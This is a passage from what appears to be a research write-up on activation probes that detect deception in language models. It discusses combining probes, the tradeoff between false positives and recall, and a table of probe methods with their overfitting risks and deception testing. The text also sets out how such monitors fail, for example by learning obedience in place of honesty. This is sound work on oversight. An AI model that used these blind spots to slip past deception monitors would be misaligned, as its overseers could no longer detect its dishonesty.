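Averaging probes can make an error they share worse, just as a wider activation can. Suppose eight probes each have an AUROC of 0.39 because they have learned to associate honesty with obedience. If their noise is otherwise independent, their average has an AUROC of about 0.21. A useful combination therefore needs probes trained on datasets with different correlates of deception, not just different random samples.

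Another option is to run several specialised probes and flag a reply if any of them does. This can catch more kinds of deception, but sixteen probes with a 1% false positive rate each would together flag about 15% of honest replies if their errors were independent. Keeping the combined rate at 1% requires a higher threshold for every probe. With 400 active features and a full-strength signal, that lowers recall from 81% to 49% for the probe trained on the kind of deception present. Learning how to weight the probes could do better, but it requires labelled examples that none of them were trained on.

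### Data, overfitting and tests on deception

Dictionary methods use mostly unlabelled activations, so they suit a developer with plenty of ordinary text and few examples of deception. Methods for reading bound relations need labels that cover different agents and roles, and more flexible versions need more labels. The last column covers only the studies discussed here.

| Method | Errors it may reduce | Data needed | Main risk of overfitting | Tested on deception |
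|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pursuit or IHT-SAE | Crosstalk, fixed overlap | Many unlabelled activations; labels to identify the deception feature | The dictionary fits familiar combinations of features | No |
| Sparse autoencoder probe | Distractors that a person can recognise | Many unlabelled activations; tens to hundreds of labels | The probe selects features that match the label by coincidence | Candidate features only |
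| Hyperdimensional Probe | Binding | Hundreds of thousands of texts with codes | The network memorises pairs | No |
| Propositional probe | Binding by tags | Labelled names and attributes; texts with known pairings | The tag subspace reflects order in the templates | On wrong answers about the prompt, not on deception datasets |
| Quadratic probe | Binding, exclusive-or | A few hundred labels for a single product; probably tens of thousands for a flexible version | Many more weights than examples | No |
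| Attention or other multi-token nonlinear probe | Binding, diluted signals | Many labelled texts of varied length and format; Hollinsworth and colleagues used 163,016 | The probe learns position or format | Yes, but without swapping the deceiver |
| Average of several probes | Estimation error, independent noise | Separate training sets or layers | Low for a plain average; higher if the weights are learned | Yes, as an average over layers |
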